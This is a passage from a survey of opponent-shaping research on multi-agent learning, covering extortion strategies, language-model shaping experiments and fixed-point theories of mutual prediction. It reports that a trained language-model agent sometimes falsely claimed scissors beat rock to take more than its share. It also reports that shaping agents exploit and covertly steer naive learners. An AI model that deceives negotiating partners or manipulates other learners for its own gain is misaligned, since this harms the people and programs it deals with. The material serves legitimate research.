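
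### Results from games to language models

In 2024, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and did about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game. Their largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven players eat apples that regrow only near other apples. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next best method 0.94. Advantage Alignment's score is from the best of ten training runs, following the rules of an earlier contest.

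The agents' behavior depended heavily on the strength of shaping, κ. At κ = 0.5 most agents ate apples as fast as they could, and at κ = 1 they guarded their own bushes. At κ = 2 they moved along set paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush, which was best for the group but let greedy outsiders exploit them.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the method to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their games included Split, in which two agents repeatedly divide items they value differently, and Trust-and-Split, in which each agent's valuation is private and the agents exchange messages first. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model they tested greedy. The table shows average scores per round over eight runs, with the first-named agent's score first.

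| Pairing | Split | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Always cooperative with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed opponents. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to take more than its share, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. Agents trained against Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. When κ was set to zero and everything else was unchanged, training produced greedy agents in all three games, so the extra term was necessary.

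The method ended in greedy play in two of eight runs, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3, broke down, although the researchers had not tuned the settings for that model. The method also requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards, during training but not afterwards.

### Climate investment and a second source of cooperation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. At the original setting, even extreme incentives to invest responsibly barely changed the outcome, so the researchers first had to make spending on mitigation 70 times as effective. With more than two agents, the formula replaces A₂(t) with the sum of the other agents' advantages.

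In the modified simulation, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary learning, with less spending on mitigation and the same final climate risk. It kept working with up to ten agents, whereas agents trained directly on everyone's summed rewards did poorly with more than four.

Duque and colleagues attribute part of this success to an estimation error. The agents use a second network, the critic, to predict future results. While the agents are improving, the critic's predictions lag behind and are too low, so results are better than predicted. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, whatever the other agents did, and the formula reinforces actions that help them. Early in training, Advantage Alignment therefore behaves partly like training on summed rewards, which helps agents avoid mutual defection. The bias fades as the critic's predictions become more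 accurate.

A lagging critic can't explain the language-model results, because Piche and colleagues compared each game's result with the average of other games played from the same random starting conditions instead of using a critic. Their agents also withdrew cooperation from greedy opponents, which a general bias towards helping others would not produce.

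## Extortion of simpler learners, and what happens when two extorters meet

Two copies of a shaping algorithm often learn to cooperate. An agent that faces a simpler learner can do better than mutual cooperation by making cooperation the learner's best reply while keeping most of the gains for itself. Game theorists discovered this strategy, called extortion, some years before LOLA.

### A strategy that fixes the split

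Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant" because the player chooses probabilities that set a determinant in their proof to zero.

Suppose Alice wants to save three times as much as Bob, compared with the loss of 2 that each has under mutual defection. If L₁ is her average loss over a very long game without discounting, and L₂ is Bob's, she wants

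2 − L₁ = 3(2 − L₂)

The second column of this table gives a memory-one policy that enforces the relation.

| Last round (Alice, Bob) | Probability that Alice cooperates next | Change from her last move | 3L₂ − L₁ − 4 in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 0.3 | −0.7 | −7 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 0.5 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

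The third column subtracts Alice's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) from her probability of cooperating next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column rearranges the relation she wants so that it holds when the column averages zero. Each entry is ten times the entry to its left, so this column averages zero too. The argument holds however Bob chooses his moves, so a longer memory doesn't help him escape.

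Bob can now lower his own loss only by lowering Alice's three times as much. If he always defects, the two get stuck in mutual defection and lose 2 each. He does best by always cooperating. Alice then cooperates in five rounds out of seven, which gives her a loss of 0.71 and him a loss of 1.57.

A naive learner finds this reply without understanding it. Suppose Bob always defects, but tries cooperating once after a round of mutual defection, which lowers his payoff by 1. Alice then cooperates with probability 0.5, and after each round in which she cooperates, she does so again with probability 0.3, even though Bob has gone back to defecting. On average she cooperates for 0.71 rounds, each of which raises Bob's payoff by 2. Bob's net gain is 0.43 and Alice's is 1.29, so Bob's gradient favours cooperating a little more often.

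Press and Dyson simulated learners that improved their scores in small steps against a fixed extorter with an extortion factor of 5. Every learner they tried ended up giving the extorter the highest score its strategy allows, though they did not prove that this must happen.

If Alice uses a general factor χ instead of 3, her loss against a fully cooperative Bob is (2 + χ)/(1 + 2χ). As χ grows, her loss falls towards 0.5 and Bob's rises towards 2, at which point he has no reason to cooperate. When χ = 1, the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

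### The player who adapts gives in

Alice's power comes from staying fixed while Bob learns. If Bob thinks she might change her strategy, he can refuse to cooperate and wait for a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game and point out that refusing is futile if Alice has set her strategy and "gone to lunch".

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies, which they call unbending, against which an extorter does best by asking for an equal split. One kind accepts a worse result than the other player whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation. Suppose Bob fixes a strategy that makes his loss exceed 1 by twice as much as Alice's does. If she demands a factor of 3, she loses 1.4 and he loses 1.8. If she lowers the factor to 1, both lose 1. So Alice will lower her factor if she adjusts it to reduce her own loss.

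Experiments with people are consistent with this. Chen and Fu cite studies in which people refused to cooperate fully with extorters out of concern for fairness, which lowered both sides' payoffs. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity when people knew they were playing a computer and the game was long enough. Over half of the extorting programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Refusal makes sense as a way to get the other player to change strategy, and these subjects knew their opponent could not be persuaded.

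### What M-FOS did to other learners

In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against three other algorithms without giving it any knowledge of zero-determinant strategies. The table shows the average losses per round in each pairing, with M-FOS's loss first. M-MAML is a baseline that learns only a good starting policy, usually close to tit-for-tat, and takes naive learning steps from there.

| Opponent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
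|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.51, 2.14 | −0.20, 0.20 | −0.97, 1.03 |
| LOLA | 0.73, 2.09 | −0.19, 0.19 | 0.94, −0.87 |
| M-MAML | 0.67, 1.86 | −0.22, 0.22 | −0.86, 1.08 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner and LOLA both did worse against M-FOS than the mutual-defection loss of 2. Extortion alone can't do this to Bob in the long run, because he can always defect. M-FOS did it by changing its policy as the learner changed. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection, so the learner was always adapting to a policy that M-FOS was about to drop.

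To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that sees M-FOS's next policy and computes the best reply to it before playing. M-FOS could no longer exploit its opponent's slow learning. It converged to a policy close to zero-determinant extortion, with a loss of 0.71, the same as Alice's in the example above.

Reasoning one level deeper in the regress of higher-order models had gained nothing against LOLA in 2018, but M-FOS exploited LOLA by planning across a hundred updates. This result depended on the optimiser, and the table reports the better of two for each pairing. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO instead of a genetic algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA lost 1.03 and 1.02, close to the losses under mutual cooperation. Against the naive learner, PPO found the harsher policy. The genetic algorithm left the learner with a loss of 1.69, lower than under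 mutual defection.

In Chicken, the advantage again goes to whichever learner commits first. LOLA beat M-FOS when M-FOS had to start from a random policy, because LOLA usually goes straight after a single update and M-FOS could then only swerve. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it gained 0.5 and LOLA lost 1.5.

### Helpful and harmful influence

Any player of the prisoner's dilemma can guarantee itself a loss of at most 2 by always defecting. A learner that ends up with a lower loss has gained from the interaction, even if the other agent took most of the gain, while one with a higher loss would have done better by always defecting. Textbook extortion is unfair but still leaves a cooperating victim with a loss below 2, whereas M-FOS pushed the losses of LOLA and the naive learner above 2.

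The same test works in matching pennies, where playing 50/50 guarantees an average payoff of zero. It works less well in Chicken, because almost any outcome is better than a crash, which has a payoff of −100. A fairer comparison for Chicken is with what two naive learners achieve.

The next table gives rewards, so higher is better. The Shaper figures are per episode and come from Khan and colleagues. The language-model figures are per round and come from Garcia Segura and colleagues.

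| Shaping agent and game | Shaping agent | Naive learner | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper, Coin Game | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47, 0.26 |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56, 5.56 |
| Language model, prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Language model, matching pennies | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.03, 0.03 |
| Language model, Chicken | 2.98 | 1.01 | 2.00, 2.00 |
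| Language model, stag hunt | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30, 1.30 |
| Language model, altered prisoner's dilemma | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Shaper also exploited naive learners in the plain matrix games. In matching pennies it won 0.9 points per round from a naive learner, and in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds its average loss was 0.1, compared with 2.8 for the learner.

Shaping may not explain all of the Coin Game result. Khan and colleagues noticed that an experienced agent can take every coin before a beginner reaches it, so the beginner never learns anything. They recommend checking that beginners can still learn against a skilled but naive player. Other details do look like extortion. When Shaper had been taking coins of the learner's colour and the learner had taken only its own, Shaper still went for its own colour about a quarter of the time, occasionally rewarding the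 learner for cooperating.

In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the coins a player holds determine how it plays, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins in the early episodes, especially the "defect" ones. This left the learner with "cooperate" coins, which it kept collecting because they brought some reward. Although the learner did not freely choose this outcome, both players ended up with about four times the score of two naive learners.

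### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted Shaper to language models in 2025, using Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. In each training trial, the two models played five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. As with Shaper, only the naive model updated its weights between episodes. The shaping model's prompt contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which replaced Shaper's memory.

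In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping model came close to the largest reward the game offers. It cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and then slowly withdrew it. When the researchers gave a naive model the running count without the longer training horizon, it did not learn to shape, so the extra information alone can't explain the result.

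The naive model's reward of 0.10 is surprisingly low, because it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. The result therefore reflects the weakness of this learner as much as the strength of the shaper. The naive models varied in how cooperative they were at the start, but all were exploited almost completely, the more cooperative ones slightly more so.

In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing worthwhile, so naive pairs usually settled for hares. The shaping model led its partner to hunt stag, which was already the best outcome for itself. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaping model's reward for mutual cooperation until that became its best outcome. This result shows that a well-meaning agent can steer a selfish one towards cooperation, but not that a selfish agent would want to.

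### Two extorters

If Alice and Bob both use the extortion strategy from the first example and never change it, each demands three times the other's saving. Both demands can be met only if neither saves anything, so they defect forever. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents against naive learners, then paired the agents with each other on the grid without further training. Two copies of the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, scored 0 each. Two copies of Shaper, which can use memory to adjust its behaviour during the trial, scored 16.48 each.

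Two extorters who keep learning can start to move away from mutual defection. Suppose Bob once cooperates after mutual defection, and both otherwise stick to their strategies. They go through a few rounds of partial cooperation before they return to mutual defection. Over those rounds, Bob saves a total of 1.25 on average and Alice 3.75. Bob's saving is about three times what he would get from the same move if he otherwise always defected, because an extorter answers some of Alice's cooperation with his own. When Bob follows his gradient between games, he therefore becomes more likely to cooperate after mutual defection, and by symmetry so does Alice.

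This is the core of an explanation by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. It has three steps:

1. An agent that can observe a naive learner over many updates learns to extort it. This pulls the agent away from unconditional defection, since a defector gains nothing from a learner's willingness to adapt.
2. When two such agents train against each other, each one's extortion rewards the other for cooperating more, and both become cooperative.
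3. A population that contains both naive learners and learning-aware agents supplies both pressures at once. The naive learners keep the agents from settling into defection, and the other learning-aware agents keep them from settling into extortion.

Meulemans and colleagues checked each step in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients and 32 random starts. Agents that began as pure defectors learned to extort naive learners, and extorters that then trained against each other learned to cooperate. Agents in the mixed population cooperated even when they had started as defectors, but those in a population of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. These agents never saw a partner learn within an episode, so they had no evidence that reciprocity could change a partner's behavior.

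The account also explains why M-FOS agents needed to begin training against naive learners, and it predicts that the pressures on a LOLA agent depend on how many learning steps it simulates. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its opponent's current policy. After one or a few steps, this learner is still close to the real opponent, which is another LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. After many steps, the learner has drifted away from the real opponent, and only the pressure to extort remains.

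Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but did badly together when they looked many steps ahead. A new naive learner trained against a 20-step LOLA policy ended up in unfair cooperation, so the policies were not simple defection. Adding the agent's ordinary gradient, which treats the real opponent as it is, improved the results again. Looking far ahead does not by itself prevent cooperation, since the MeVa agents of Cooijmans and colleagues also do so and cooperated in the same game. Unlike LOLA agents, they predict the steps of a partner that looks ahead too.

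### A gradient that gives shaping its due

Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), an estimator for games without exact gradients. It corrects a flaw in earlier trial-and-error methods.

If a naive learner makes each update from a batch of B parallel games, each action by the shaping agent has two effects. It changes the rest of the current episode in its own game, and it changes the learner's update by an amount proportional to 1/B, which affects later episodes in every game. An estimator that treats each game separately counts all of the first effect but only 1/B of the second. With 100 parallel games, it underweights shaping by a factor of 100 relative to rewards in the current episode.

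COALA-PG instead holds each action responsible for

(1/B) × [losses in the rest of this episode, in this game + losses in all later episodes, in all games]

It multiplies this number by the gradient of the action's log-probability and adds the products over all actions and all B games. Adding instead of averaging matters because each action's influence on the learner shrinks as the batch grows, while the number of actions grows at the same rate. The estimate is correct on average and requires no second derivatives or access to the learner's parameters or learning rule.

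Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent networks that read everything that had happened since the learner's first episode. The agents were not told whether they faced a naive learner or another agent like themselves. When trained with COALA-PG in a mixed population, they worked this out from play and cooperated with each other. They extorted the naive learners, first coaxing them into cooperating and then taking advantage of them towards the end. The same networks ended up defecting when trained with the M-FOS update or with an estimator that ignored the batch. M-FOS had produced cooperation in its original experiments, but those used exact losses and much simpler policies. Each condition had five runs.

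The researchers also used CleanUp-lite, in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone spends time cleaning a river. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Agents trained with COALA-PG shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained with the other methods, and zapped less. Naive learners ended up doing more of the cleaning than their COALA-PG partners. They nevertheless earned more than naive learners paired with the other methods' agents, because the river was cleaner and there was less zapping. (These learners did not start from scratch, as that would have taken too long.)

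### Cooperation without an assumed learning rule

In the experiments that Weis and colleagues published in February 2026, each agent acts as both the naive learner and the shaper from the three-step account. A network that reads the whole game so far can adapt to its partner during play without changing its weights. It then resembles a fast learner within a game and a slow learner between games, when its weights change.

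To learn to adapt, an agent needs partners worth adapting to, and the random memory-one policies in half of the training games supplied them. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, and agents had to work out from the moves alone what kind of partner they had. Each was a recurrent network with 128 units, and the researchers tried two training methods:

- A2C is a standard policy-gradient method that treats the other agent as part of the environment.
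- Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which is new, trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. When choosing a move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and leans towards moves with better results. The researchers then retrain the network on the games it has played, and repeat this 30 times.

With both methods, agents learned to cooperate with each other across ten runs. Neither method contains any assumption about how the other agent learns. (A theory of the equilibria that PPI reaches belongs with the formal work on agents that predict each other.)

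Agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the random policies, and also when they kept those policies but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. Knowing the partner's identity led to defection because agents no longer had to infer it from behaviour. They could learn one way of playing against fixed policies and another against learners, and the second did not have to respond to what the partner did. A partner then had nothing to gain by shaping them. Removing the random policies is a slightly less clean test for PPI, because the researchers also had to replace the games used to pretrain its network.

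They then built the process up in stages to test each link:

1. They trained an agent only against random policies. It learned to identify a new partner's policy within a game and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, by making the frozen agent's adaptation lead it into unfair cooperation.
3. They took two extorters from the second stage and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and the weight updates then made both more cooperative from the start.

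The stages worked with PPI, but not always with A2C. In the second stage, the A2C extorter had a loss of about 0.75, against about 1.1 for the PPI extorter, and its erratic play suggested that it had found a peculiar weakness in the frozen agent instead of extorting it in the usual way. In the third stage, pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection. The researchers had also tuned the A2C settings separately for each stage. The causal chain is therefore well supported for PPI, but its last step does not always hold for A2C.

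Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they adapt to their context and train on varied behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiment covered only one game, with two players at a time and very small networks. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single move shows whether a partner is cooperating. In most negotiations it takes much longer to tell, and with many players it is harder to see who is responding to whom. The language-model experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues do not test this suggestion, because their shaping models faced only naive partners.

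### Is this manipulation?

A shaping agent changes what another agent learns to do, for its own benefit and usually without the other agent being able to tell. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that language models that keep learning from their interactions could be exploited by opponents who have no access to them. Khan and colleagues say that shaping "can be used for good and bad".

In the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues and of Weis and colleagues, agents cooperated because their partners could be extorted, and mutual defection returned when the easily influenced partners were removed. Making agents impossible to extort could therefore prevent cooperation, since an agent that never yields to pressure gives its partner no reason to offer anything.

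This is a good argument against making agents unresponsive, but a weaker one for tolerating extortion. Chen and Fu's unbending strategies respond to their partner and still make extortion unprofitable, although someone has to choose such a strategy and stick to it. The training pressure also doesn't require real victims. LOLA's naive learners exist only in its calculations, and Weis and colleagues' random policies have no interests and appear only in training.

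In the mixed populations of Meulemans and colleagues, agents that had learned to cooperate with agents like themselves still recognised naive learners from their play and extorted them. Their cooperation depended on the partner's ability to resist, so it offers little protection to people or programs that learn more simply than these agents do.

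## Regress in predicting decisions, and what formal theory offers

LOLA and its successors predict how another agent's policy will change between games. A different regress can arise within a single game, even if nobody is learning. Suppose Alice wants to cooperate only if Bob will, and Bob wants to cooperate only if Alice will. Alice then has to predict Bob's decision, which depends on his prediction of hers, which depends on her prediction of his. Even if two agents can resolve this regress, they may still mispredict each other's learning.

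### Transparent agents

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) studies agents that can read each other's policies. The agents play a single round, update their policies, and play again. In each round, an agent either predicts the other's move and responds to it or chooses its own move independently. Every agent must choose independently with probability at least ε, which ends the regress.

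Suppose both agents answer independently with probability exactly ε. Otherwise Alice simulates Bob, who inside her simulation either answers at once or simulates her. The chain contains exactly k predictions with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, so its average length is

(1 − ε)/ε

At ε = 0.1, the average is 9 predictions, and only about one chain in 200 reaches 50. At ε = 0.001, the value Hutter used, the average is 999.

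The agents don't have to run these simulations, because a formula gives the result. Let Alice cooperate with probability c when she answers independently, a when she predicts cooperation and b when she predicts defection. If w₁ and w₂ are the agents' overall probabilities of cooperating, then

w₁ = εc + (1 − ε)[b + (a − b)w₂]

and Bob has an equation of the same form. These are two linear equations in two unknowns, with exactly one solution whenever ε is positive.

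Even a tiny ε can determine the outcome. Suppose both agents copy their predictions, so a = 1 and b = 0. Without independent answers, the equations require only that w₁ = w₂, which allows mutual cooperation, mutual defection and everything in between. With any positive ε, the only solution is certain cooperation if the independent answer is to cooperate, or certain defection if it is to defect. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the cooperative version in 2019 as εGroundedFairBot. It defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε, so it gives the other agent much the same incentive as tit-for-tat, but within a single round.

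### Learning to be transparent and fair

Hutter wanted to know whether LOLA and SOS agents would learn such policies. He used exact LOLA and a corresponding version of SOS, and first tested both on two games without mutual prediction.

In the Ultimatum game, an SOS responder never moves towards rejecting an unfair offer. The responder has only one parameter, so the direction rule gives its update the same sign as LookAhead's, which is always towards accepting. A LOLA responder with a look-ahead rate of 1 does move towards rejection from some starting points.

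In the Tandem game, two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. Choosing which algorithm to deploy is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better with LOLA whatever the other chose, but both would be better off if both chose SOS.

Hutter then let the agents predict each other's moves in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In both games, mutual cooperation (in Chicken, both swerving) earns each agent 30, and an agent that defects alone earns 40 while the other gets 0. Mutual defection earns each agent 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and −30 in Chicken. The table gives the first agent's reward after 1,000 learning steps, averaged over 100 runs, when both agents use LOLA with an actual learning rate of 1.

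| First agent's look-ahead rate | Second agent's look-ahead rate | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 29.6 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 29.4 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners that started from random policies learned to defect. When they started close to εGroundedFairBot, they mostly cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred learning steps. Against a near-copy of that policy, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, but then its partner no longer has a reason to cooperate. LOLA's shaping term counteracts this drift. Cooperation was almost certain when the look-ahead rate was about three times the actual learning rate, and SOS gave similar results. An agent gained nothing by using a higher look-ahead rate than its partner.

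The learned policies only approximated εGroundedFairBot. Both agents cooperated when they predicted cooperation, but the one with the slightly higher reward often defected when it answered independently. Its partner tolerated this, sometimes cooperating even after predicting defection.

The results were worse in Chicken. When two naive learners played each other, one always swerved and the other always went straight, for an average reward of 20. Two LOLA agents with equal, intermediate look-ahead rates sometimes learned to swerve together, while two SOS agents did no better than naive learners. With unequal rates, one agent could force the other to swerve. An agent with a rate of 3 beat one with a rate of 1, but an agent with a rate of 10 earned 0 against one with a rate of 1.

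When Hutter replaced the exact updates with Taylor approximations, high look-ahead rates led both LOLA and SOS agents to crash. Each agent expected the other to move a long way towards swerving in its next learning step. SOS's safeguard failed because it compares the update with LookAhead's, which relies on the same expectation. The agents could predict each other's moves perfectly but still treated each other as naive learners, so the ε rule had solved only one of the two regresses.

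### The grain-of-truth problem

Most agents can't read each other's policies and have to infer them from play. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the other's strategy and gives each a prior probability. It updates these probabilities as it plays and chooses the best response to its current beliefs. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two such agents in a repeated game learn to predict each other, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, if each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other really uses. This condition is called a "grain of truth".

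This condition is hard to meet. Bob's real strategy is the best response to his own beliefs, so Alice's list has to include it, and his list has to include hers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where this works. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, both lists contain every strategy that cooperates until a certain round, or until the other agent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever Alice believes about Bob's chosen round, her best response is also on the list.

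The example no longer works if the list includes tit-for-tat, because the best response is then a strategy that isn't on the list. Alice could add the missing strategy, but that would change Bob's beliefs and therefore his best response, which might now be missing from her list. Listing all computable strategies doesn't solve the problem either, since a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the agents it reasons about.

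### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle, an idea that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

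The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Matching pennies has the same structure, and in its only equilibrium both players choose at random.

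Now suppose the list contains every strategy that a program can compute with the help of one shared reflective oracle. To find a best response, a program has to determine which action has the lower expected loss. It can do this by querying the oracle, which also settles ties. The best responses are therefore already on the list, and it needs no additions.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used this construction to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for known repeated games. (Marcus Hutter is not the Hutter who wrote about transparent agents.) If the agents don't know which game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies, one of which repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always shows heads. Each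 is so sure that leaving its routine would bring lasting disaster that it never tries. Agents avoid this trap if they use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act on it for a while, and then pick again.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to opponent-aware learning. They object that learning-aware methods often assume the other agents are not learning-aware. Their agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent, its surroundings and the other agents, including how they learn. Each agent uses a single model to predict both what it will observe and what it will do. Learning is then part of behaviour, so predicting another agent's next update and predicting its next decision become the same problem.

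A universe that contains an agent's predictions must also contain the other agents' predictions about that agent. To make these mutual predictions consistent, Meulemans and colleagues construct a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that one exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, and simpler universes have higher prior probability.

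They describe the result as "infinite-order theory of mind", but the agents don't work through infinitely many levels. The agents' predictions converge to the truth because their hypotheses include the real universe, which includes what the other agents predict. The guarantee covers only the long run and the course of play that actually happens, so early predictions can be wrong, and predictions about moves that nobody makes can stay wrong.

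Self-prediction also changes what counts as a good decision. A self-predicting agent judges an action by what else would probably be true if it took that action. Suppose Alice believes that Bob, who resembles her, will make the same choice as she does with probability s. With the usual prisoner's dilemma losses, she expects to lose 3 − 2s if she cooperates and 2s if she defects, so she cooperates when s is above 0.75. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, and they disagree about whether it is rational. If Alice considered only what her choice *causes*, she would defect, because her choice has no effect on Bob's. A LOLA agent, by contrast, cooperates because of the effect it expects to have on its partner's learning.

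The corresponding equilibrium is the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach such equilibria if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which their beliefs about their similarity are also correct.

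### From the theory to Predictive Policy Improvement

No computer can consider every computable universe. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which Weis and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments, replaces that collection with one network that predicts the course of play. Let p(a | h) be the network's prediction that its own agent will take action a after history h, and let Q(h, a) be the total future loss it predicts after that action. The agent then acts with probabilities

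π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(−βQ(h, a))

so it does roughly what it expects itself to do, but leans towards actions with lower predicted losses.

In the derivation, the agent chooses a policy π to minimise its expected loss plus a penalty, weighted by 1/β, for departing from p. Solving this exactly is a full planning problem, because a new policy also changes which histories occur. Weis and colleagues keep the histories as the network predicts them and assume that the agent will follow p after the current action. This approximation is correct to first order near p, and the formula above solves the approximate problem exactly. At β = 0.01, the setting in the experiments, an action whose predicted total loss is 10 lower than the alternative's becomes only about 10 per cent more likely relative to that alternative.

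The networks then retrain on the play that results. A predictive equilibrium is a set of networks in which each one is the best available predictor of the play that they jointly produce. Weis and colleagues prove several results about it:

- A local version exists, in which no small change to a network's weights improves its predictions to first order. The proof needs the weights to lie in a bounded, convex set and the gradients to be continuous.
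- A mixed version exists, in which agents randomise over networks, under similar conditions.
- A version with a single, globally best network per agent exists if one network can always reproduce the average of two others' predictions. This is only approximately true of large networks.
- If every network predicts perfectly, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium.

None of these theorems shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and the last one allows equilibria with very poor outcomes. If a network gives defection zero probability, the formula keeps it at zero, so the agent always cooperates and the network predicts this perfectly, even if the other agent always defects. This counts as an equilibrium because the proof assumes that the agent expects the worst possible reward forever after any move it never makes. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for the same reason.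 The equilibrium theory therefore can't explain why PPI agents cooperated in the experiments, and the explanation has to come from how they trained.

The approximation also loses the guarantee that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. It replaces the universal predictor with a small network, and unlimited planning with short simulations. The networks also train on games from earlier phases, whereas the definition of a predictive equilibrium assumes they train only on current play. Each phase adds 20,000 games to an initial 200,000 between random policies, so the random games still make up about a quarter of the data in the thirtieth and last phase.

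### Comparing the fixed points

All of these approaches replace an endless chain of predictions with a requirement that the predictions agree with one another.

| Approach | What must be consistent | Does a solution exist? | Is it unique? | Can one compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent agents | Probabilities of each agent's actions | Yes, if ε > 0 | Yes | Yes, with a formula |
| Reflective oracle | Answers about the outputs of all programs | Yes | No | Only in the limit, and only for some oracles |
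| COLA | Two update rules | Unknown in general | No | Approximately, by training networks |
| PPI | Networks and the play they produce | Yes, in local and mixed versions | No | Training may or may not find one |

"In the limit" means that an algorithm can produce better and better approximations to the oracle's answers but can never determine how close they are. Leike and colleagues construct such an algorithm, which searches through partial oracles that cover more and more questions and backtracks whenever one turns out to be inconsistent.

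The literature connects only some of these rows. Hutter combined mutual prediction with LOLA, Meulemans and colleagues present their theory as a way to avoid the inconsistent assumptions of learning-aware methods, and Weis and colleagues derive PPI from that theory. Weis and colleagues also list COLA among the methods that become inconsistent when the opponent is learning-aware, although Willi and colleagues designed COLA to remove that inconsistency between two COLA agents. The parallel between COLA's equations and a reflective oracle is an analogy that neither line of work has proved as a theorem.

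The analogy helps explain why existence is easier to prove for the oracle, which can randomise when neither definite answer would be consistent. COLA's equations, by contrast, require one definite update for every pair of parameters and also constrain how that update changes with the parameters.

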